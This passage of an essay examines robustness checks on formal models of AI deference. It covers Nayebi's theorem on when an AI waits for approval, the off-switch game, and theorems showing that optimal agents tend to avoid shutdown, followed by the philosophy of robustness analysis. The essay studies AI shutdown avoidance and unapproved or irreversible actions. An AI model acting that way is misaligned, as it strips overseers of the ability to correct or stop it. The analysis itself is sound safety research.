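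Nayebi proves that in a single round the guarantee holds for any pattern of private information and any rate of human error. The single-round conclusion that the AI waits therefore still holds when both assumptions are relaxed together. Nayebi also notes that this result avoids the odd effects that Garber and colleagues found.

However, always waiting can lower the payoff. In the File Deletion Game, it yields 1 instead of 7/4 if the AI can't report the type of code. A truthful report raises the payoff to 2, but only if the human receives and understands it. The AI also waits before even trivial actions, like the robot that asks about the cushion.

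Nayebi also shows that "the AI waits" does not imply "waiting is good for the human", or vice versa. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human always switches the AI off when letting it act would be worse on average, and that the average value of switching off is at least zero. The first assumption again limits human error. If a supervisor approves bad actions, the AI is still guaranteed to wait, but she is not guaranteed to benefit.

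The result for several rounds allows for an AI that has learned its objective imperfectly, and sets an upper limit on the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. It assumes that any copies or helpers the AI creates inherit its objective, and that a safety failure in the current round would lose the AI more than it could gain in later rounds. The second assumption is demanding for an AI that cares about the future.

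Nayebi's formulas show how demanding this condition is. Let γ be the weight the AI gives to the next round relative to the present one. The safety margin for irreversible effects can't be larger than their weight, which was 11 in the example. The condition requires this margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest payoff. Three other parts each have a larger weight than irreversible effects, so the sum is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ is below 1/9.

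An AI covered by this theorem must value the next round at less than about 11% of the present one (a discount factor, γ, below about 0.11). Few useful assistants would be so short-sighted. The upper bound on the chance of failure also weakens as the game gets longer, because it includes the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. At γ = 0.1, this sum is 11,111 after five rounds. The bound is zero for any number of rounds if the AI has learned its objective perfectly and plans perfectly, but otherwise small errors quickly make it uninformative.

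An attacker who rewrites the objective removes the guarantee. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered AI will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Nayebi's theorem replaces the AI's reason to wait rather than relaxing an assumption about the human, so it should be compared with the off-switch game carefully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether an AI that simply wants what the human wants would let her switch it off. Joint tests weaken their answer, and Nayebi's theorem doesn't restore it. Nayebi instead shows designers which objective would make the AI wait even when waiting lowers the payoff. Whether anyone can train an AI to have such an objective is a separate problem, and Nayebi doesn't offer the framework as a ready-made solution for current language models.

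### Theorems about power-seeking

Other models leave out the human's answer and are used to study how many goals would lead an AI to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that for most goals, in a specific sense of "most", the best plan keeps many options open, which often means staying on.

A small example shows the counting behind the theorem. An AI can switch off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and "off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the best plan is to stay on.

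The general theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The AI follows the best possible plan for its goal.
- It can see the full state of its environment, which has a finite number of states.
- The environment has a suitable symmetry, so that the options open to an AI that stays on include a copy of those open to one that switches off.
- "Most goals" refers to rearrangements of rewards among outcomes, each counted equally, whatever goals training is likely to produce.
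- For the strongest results about avoiding shutdown, the AI cares about its average reward over the long run.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax the first two assumptions together, so the AI need not be optimal or see everything. They require instead that its decisions be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing the AI's goal can redirect it from one outcome to any of several others. They show that many ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning, have this property, and that the tendency to keep options open remains.

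In the four-state example, suppose the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an imperfect AI picks each final state with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. This AI is more likely to stay on than to switch off in the same 18 arrangements of rewards in which the perfect planner stays on, so dropping optimality in this way does not change the result.

But suppose the AI can't choose among the three states once it has stayed on, and ends up in one at random. It then compares the reward for "off" with the average of the other three. If the rewards are 10, 9, 8 and 0, it stays on only when "off" has the reward of 0, which is 6 of the 24 arrangements. The tendency has reversed because extra options are of little use to an AI that can't choose among them. This AI isn't retargetable in the required sense, since it still chooses "off" under most arrangements of the rewards. Relaxing one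 assumption is enough to cause the reversal, so it isn't a joint reversal.

Counting all goals equally is a further simplification. If training made "off" the most rewarding state for 60% of the goals an AI might end up with, a perfect planner would usually switch off. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, counted only goals consistent with the rewards the AI received in training. Under their own simplifying assumptions, they found that an AI facing a new choice about shutdown would still be likely to avoid being shut down.

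None of these three papers reports a joint reversal. The conclusion held under the joint test in Turner and Tadepalli's paper, though only for retargetable AIs. A harder test would combine limited planning with the goals that a particular training method tends to produce. The modeller would need evidence about those goals, because the share of AIs that avoid shutdown depends on how much weight each goal receives.

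## What a passed or failed joint test says about the world

A joint test compares models with one another. Garber and colleagues found that an AI does best by running legacy code without asking, but they found this by solving a game, not by observing a real AI or supervisor. Philosophers of science disagree about whether we can learn about the thing modelled from such comparisons. The dispute began in biology in the 1960s and mostly concerns tests that change a few assumptions and keep the rest.

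### The case for trusting a result that survives

The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that modellers who can't avoid false assumptions should build several models that make different ones. If the models give the same result, it probably comes from what they have in common. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg later turned this into a procedure, summarised by Kuorikoski and colleagues. The modeller checks whether several models imply the same result, looks for a structure they share, states the claim that this structure produces the result, and tests how far it holds as the parameters change.

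The standard example is the Volterra principle about predators and prey. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), writes the model as two equations, with x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy

Prey multiply at the rate α, predators die at the rate γ, and the product terms describe predators eating prey. The populations are steady at x = γ/δ prey and y = α/β predators. A poison that kills both species at the rate k lowers α by k and raises γ by k, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. With α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, there are 50 prey and 10 predators, and a poison with k = 0.1 changes these numbers to 60 and 9.

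The model assumes, among other things, that prey can't hide. Modellers later let prey hide, and the principle still held. On Levins's and Weisberg's view, this is a reason to think the principle depends on how the two species affect each other's growth, not on the false assumption about hiding.

Kuorikoski and colleagues make the same case for economics, but they add that agreement among models is not empirical evidence and should raise confidence in a result only if the models' shared core is reasonably realistic.

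The argument also depends on what the models share, which may be more than the modeller intended. In the two-outcome off-switch game with an 80% chance of a good action, the AI defers in three of the four versions. All three contain the intended core, an AI that is unsure about an action and a human whose answer is informative. But they also share the false assumption that the human never errs or that her answer is free, so it would be a mistake to attribute the deference to the core alone.

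The independence that Kuorikoski and colleagues require doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns versions of the *same* assumption. They ask that two such versions should not be expected to cause the same error. For example, a transport cost that uses up part of each shipment distorts a model differently from one that rises in line with distance. They add that independence between different assumptions within one model is usually not what matters, but a joint reversal depends on how those assumptions combine.

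### Replacing one falsehood with another

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) argue in *Buyer beware* that robustness analysis helps modellers discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. A modeller who swaps one false assumption for another still has a result that depends on a falsehood. They also reject the reply that the second assumption may be closer to the truth. They know of no successful account of approximate truth, and they think many modelling assumptions aren't close to the truth on any account.

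Horn's model of how the mix of trees in a forest changes over time assumes that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. Horn tested that assumption but kept other false assumptions in place. In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) concede that checking one assumption while others remain false is not enough to make a theorem credible. This concession matters because a one-at-a-time test consists entirely of such checks.

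Odenbaugh and Alexandrova ask for "absolute" robustness, in which a true assumption eventually replaces every false one. The 2012 reply objects that only reality itself could meet this standard, and that by the same reasoning a model with a slightly wrong gravitational constant would fail to represent gravity at all. It argues instead that confidence should grow gradually as a community of modellers replaces more assumptions, with some members trying to break the result.

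For some simplifications, a modeller can answer the objection without knowing the true values. In the two-outcome game at p = 0.8, the AI defers by a margin of 0.01 when the human errs 12% of the time and asking lowers the payoff by 0.07. Raising either number reduces the margin, so the AI also defers at every smaller error rate and loss from asking. Both tested values may be false, but the result holds if the true values are no larger. Two formulas for consumers' tastes can't be ordered this way, so Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection is stronger there.

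### Covering every possibility

Levins described a condition in 1993 that would remove the dependence on falsehoods. If the alternatives to an assumption cover every possibility, and the core yields the result with each, then it yields the result whichever alternative is true. A list of alternatives that covers every possibility without overlap is a *partition*. Gareth Fuller and Armin Schulz's *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) defends robustness analysis. A partition lets the modeller answer Odenbaugh and Alexandrova directly, because the modeller needs to know only that one of the alternatives is true.

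A joint reversal shows that the list has to contain every combination of the possibilities. Suppose that the human either never errs or errs 12% of the time, that asking carries a penalty of either 0 or 0.12, and that nothing else is possible. A one-at-a-time test covers both possibilities for the human and both for the penalty, and the AI defers each time. The modeller has worked through two complete partitions, but she needs the partition made up of the four combinations. She has tried only three of them, leaving out the case where the human errs 12% of the time and asking carries a penalty of 0.12.

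Testing three of the four combinations can still leave out the most likely one. If each relaxation has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the other, the untested combination, in which both are true, has a probability of 81%, and the three tested combinations have a total probability of only 19%.

Kuorikoski and colleagues think requiring a complete list is too strict, because modellers can rarely write one. A general proof can sometimes replace the list. Mathematicians eventually proved the Volterra principle without its problematic assumptions, for example, although Kuorikoski and colleagues regard this as an exception. For relaxations that push the conclusion in only one direction, testing the worst case is enough.

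### Whether agreeing models are independent witnesses

Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account of robustness does not require a complete list. He argues that agreement between methods supports a hypothesis when each new method could have given a different result if a rival explanation were true. For example, when Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, one explanation was that pollen moves itself. Later experimenters saw inorganic particles jiggle too, which ruled that out and supported Einstein's explanation that water molecules were hitting the particles.

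Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this reasoning for experiments but argues that it fails for models with incompatible assumptions. The truth of a result can explain why two models agree only if both are reliable on that point, and not by luck. If they contradict each other about something that matters, they can't both be reliable in this way. If the contradiction doesn't matter, they were bound to agree, and the second model adds nothing.

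Harris illustrates this with a murder inquiry. In one room, at most one person saw the crime. In another, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so questioning more than one of them is pointless. Questioning more people in the first room can help, even though at most one of them knows who did it, because each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the real witness is among those naming that suspect. Harris suggests that agreement among models might work similarly, provided that modellers know how well their models sample the plausible models.

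A one-at-a-time test can leave out the only version of the game that might match the world. If in reality the human errs and her time costs something, each of the three passing versions is wrong about at least one of these facts. Only the fourth version includes both, and in that version the AI acts without asking.

The passes are also far from independent. If a model has ten simplifications, any two versions that each relax a different one still share the other eight. In a 2021 paper that Lehtinen discusses, Harris made a related objection to the independence condition of Kuorikoski and colleagues. The condition requires that learning of one successful derivation should not change a modeller's expectations about the next. But both derivations contain the same core, so the first success makes it more likely that the core is essential, and a second success should then be less surprising.

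### When agreement supports an empirical claim

Lehtinen, who co-wrote both papers with Kuorikoski, accepts Harris's point and builds on it with two rules. Deriving a result from a new set of assumptions raises confidence that each assumption in the set is needed. Deriving it without a given assumption lowers confidence that that assumption is needed, to zero within that family of models. The gain is real only if the modeller previously thought the dropped assumption might matter.

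Brian McLoone, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that a valid derivation is a logical truth, so learning it shouldn't change any probability. Lehtinen replies that this holds only for someone who already knows everything that follows from their assumptions. Modellers derive results because they don't already know everything their assumptions imply.

The second rule needs care when a joint reversal is possible. A modeller who applied it to the off-switch game would rule out both the infallible human and the free answers as assumptions the conclusion depends on, although the conclusion needs at least one of them. She can avoid this by treating "at least one of the two holds" as a single assumption. Every version that passes the test includes this assumption, so by Lehtinen's first rule, each pass should raise her suspicion that the conclusion depends on it.

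Neither rule supports a conclusion about the world without data. Lehtinen's main example of how data can enter is climate modelling. Climate models reproduce past warming, which scientists have measured, and predict future warming, which they can't yet measure. The measurements support the prediction only if both results depend on the same assumptions, and finding that both results are robust makes it more credible that they do. If the past result depended on carbon dioxide and the future one on a false assumption about clouds, the measurements would not support the prediction. Further modelling can therefore also weaken the support. If someone derived the past warming without carbon dioxide, the two results would no longer depend on the same assumptions, but model runs without it typically fail to reproduce the observed rise of about 1 °C.

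The same reasoning applies to trials of an AI. Suppose the trials show that the AI asks when it gives an action a 60% chance of being good. The two-outcome game predicts this even if human error and the cost of asking are both 0.12. The game also predicts asking at 80%, but only if at least one of the two is below 0.12. The result at 60% therefore gives little support to the prediction at 80%.

Lehtinen concludes that robustness can add to the support for a result but may never add much, and that a false assumption shared by every model may still be responsible for the result.

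### Models that do not come apart

All these arguments divide a model into a core and some false extras. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that this division makes three assumptions:

- In the real system, the contributions of the features that matter can be separated from those of the features that don't.
- In the model, the contributions of the accurate parts can be separated from those of the inaccurate parts.
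- The accurate parts correspond to the features that matter, so the inaccurate parts distort only what is irrelevant.

Rice thinks that the best scientific models typically don't meet these conditions. Their idealisations interact and distort most features of the system, including important ones. The idealisations are justified because they let scientists use mathematical techniques that give them the information they want. Such a model may still correctly show how an outcome depends on some key feature, even if the reasons for that dependence are very different in the world.

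How much of a joint effect can be credited to each assumption separately varies from model to model, and the size of the interaction gives a rough measure of this. In the off-switch game with equal stakes, the effects of human error and the penalty for asking add together, so each one's contribution can be stated separately. With unequal stakes, part of the effect comes from multiplying the AI's estimate by the human's error rate, and that part can't be credited to either alone. In Farhi and Werning's model of interest-rate cuts, most of the joint effect was interaction, so how much borrowing limits matter depends on how people form expectations.

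A joint test can handle this because it compares whole models, so we don't have to classify any single assumption as harmless or harmful. But it can't show the effect of an idealisation that every version keeps. For example, all four versions of the two-outcome game give the AI a definite probability that the action is good and measure the action's value to the human with a single number. If either idealisation is badly wrong, all four versions are wrong.

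Knuuttila and Morgan argue that idealisations are not easy to reverse, which raises another difficulty. A modeller who assumes an infallible human usually hasn't started from a detailed description of a fallible one, so when she drops the assumption she has no earlier description to restore and has to choose how the human errs. In the bell-curve version of the off-switch game, the AI deferred to a human who erred mostly on close calls, but not to one who erred just as often overall but without regard to the stakes. Saying that "the conclusion survives human error" therefore claims too much unless the author specifies which errors.

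### What follows from a pass or a failure

If the conclusion passes, it follows from the core together with the particular replacements the modeller made. The test doesn't show that the core is true or that the replacements are realistic, and it doesn't cover factors that nobody listed.

Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that a failure can mean either that the original result came from a false assumption made for convenience, or that the relaxed factor is a real influence that the first model left out. In Krugman's model of industrial clusters, farm goods cost nothing to transport. When economists added a high enough cost, industry stayed spread out even where cheap transport for manufactured goods would otherwise have concentrated it. They took this as a discovery that the cost of moving farm goods affects where firms settle, and they kept the original claim for cases where that cost is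 low.

The failure of deference at p = 0.8 can also be read both ways. A theorist may conclude that the AI was willing to ask partly because the model assumed perfect answers and no penalty for asking. An engineer may conclude that supervisors' accuracy and workload are worth measuring. Evidence about real supervisors would show how often the failure matters.

### Contrived reversals

A critic can overturn almost any conclusion if there are enough relaxations to choose from. Suppose a conclusion holds by a margin of 0.20 and there are twenty possible relaxations. Ten lower the quantity by 0.03 each, ten raise it by 0.03 each, and the effects add. All twenty together cancel out, leaving the margin at 0.20. But any seven that lower the quantity, made without any that raise it, reduce it by 0.21 and reverse the conclusion. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, 1,351 reverse the conclusion,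 or about one in 776. A critic who searches for such a combination will find one, and can truthfully report that seven small, reasonable changes reverse the conclusion.

When a critic searches at length for a combination of relaxed assumptions that reverses a formal model's conclusion, there is less reason to think that the combination resembles anything real, because the critic chose the relaxations for their effect. The combination still reverses the conclusion every time, whereas a pattern found by a long search through statistical data may be due to chance and disappear in new data. The same problem arises if an author adds helpful relaxations until a failed conclusion returns.

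A list written beforehand guards against both. If the critic wrote down seven of twenty possible relaxations, and their sizes, before solving the model, readers know that the results didn't influence her choice. They can still ask why she left out the other thirteen. If some of those are at least as realistic as the seven, nobody has a reason to expect the world in which the conclusion reverses. The modeller and the critic could also ask a third person, who hasn't seen any results, to set the sizes.

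The size of each relaxation needs its own evidence, because one large relaxation can have the same effect as many small ones. If the AI receives a bonus of 0.25 for acting without asking, it will act whenever the margin is 0.20. This formally relaxes the assumption that the AI and the human have the same payoffs, but without evidence for such a bonus, the critic has just assumed an AI that prefers not to ask.

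How likely the relaxations are to hold at the same time also matters. Suppose the human's error rate and the cost of asking can each be anything from 0 to 0.12, with all values equally likely. If the margin is 0.20, the AI stops deferring only when their sum exceeds 0.20.

| How error and cost are related | How often the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|
| They vary independently | 1 case in 18 |
| A heavy workload raises both, so they are always equal | 1 case in 6 |
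| Asking more often reduces errors, so they always add up to 0.12 | Never |

Each relaxation has the same range in all three rows, so evidence about each one separately can't settle how serious the reversal is. The modeller needs to know what causes the errors and the costs.

The more relaxations a reversal needs, the harder it is to judge whether all of them are realistic. If seven relaxations each have an 80% chance of being realistic, and they are independent, there is a 21% chance that all seven are. If they aren't independent, that chance could be anything from 0% to 80%. For two such relaxations, the range is 60% to 80%.

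The conclusion determines how likely a reversal must be to matter. The claim that the AI always defers is false if even one possible combination reverses it. The claim that it usually defers can still be true if it fails to defer in 1 case in 18, though a designer may find that rate unacceptable if a bad action could do great harm.

### What to report

In a letter that Gelman (2017) published on his blog, Diomides Mavroyiannis, a doctoral student in economics, wondered why seminar speakers mention robustness checks only in passing and never say that a result failed one. This is one student's impression of statistical work, but the habit he describes would easily hide a joint reversal. A speaker presenting the two-outcome game could truthfully say "We relaxed each assumption and the result still holds" without mentioning that relaxing the assumptions together reverses it.

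A fuller report is only a few lines longer. The table shows such a report for the earlier test of the off-switch game, which had three relaxations and eight cases.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion and margin | An AI considering an action with a 70% chance of being good waits for the human; the margin is 0.30 |
| List tested, with sizes | The AI estimates the chance at 80%; the human errs 12% of the time; asking costs 0.12 |
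| Combinations run | All 8 combinations of these three relaxations |
| Combinations not run | The other 504 of the 512 combinations of the nine simplifications in the inventory, and all other sizes |
| Smallest reversing set | All three together, which bring D to −0.04 |
| Plausibility of that set | All sizes are guesses; at an error rate of 8% the AI would be indifferent; a heavy workload could raise both human error and the cost of asking |
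| Assumptions in every version | Two outcomes with equal stakes, one round, one human, one AI, shared payoffs, a human who knows all that the AI knows, an AI that maximises expected value |

The plausibility entry should cover each relaxation in the set and the set as a whole. If several reversing sets tie for smallest, the author should report the one with the best evidence, and also any larger set that has much better evidence.

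The last row, which lists what the authors didn't test, is worth including because it contains the falsehoods that worry Odenbaugh and Alexandrova and that Lehtinen concedes may still drive a result. It also shows the next modeller where to start. If no combination reversed the conclusion, the author should write "no reversal in the combinations run" and state how many were run, because "the conclusion is robust" leaves readers to guess.
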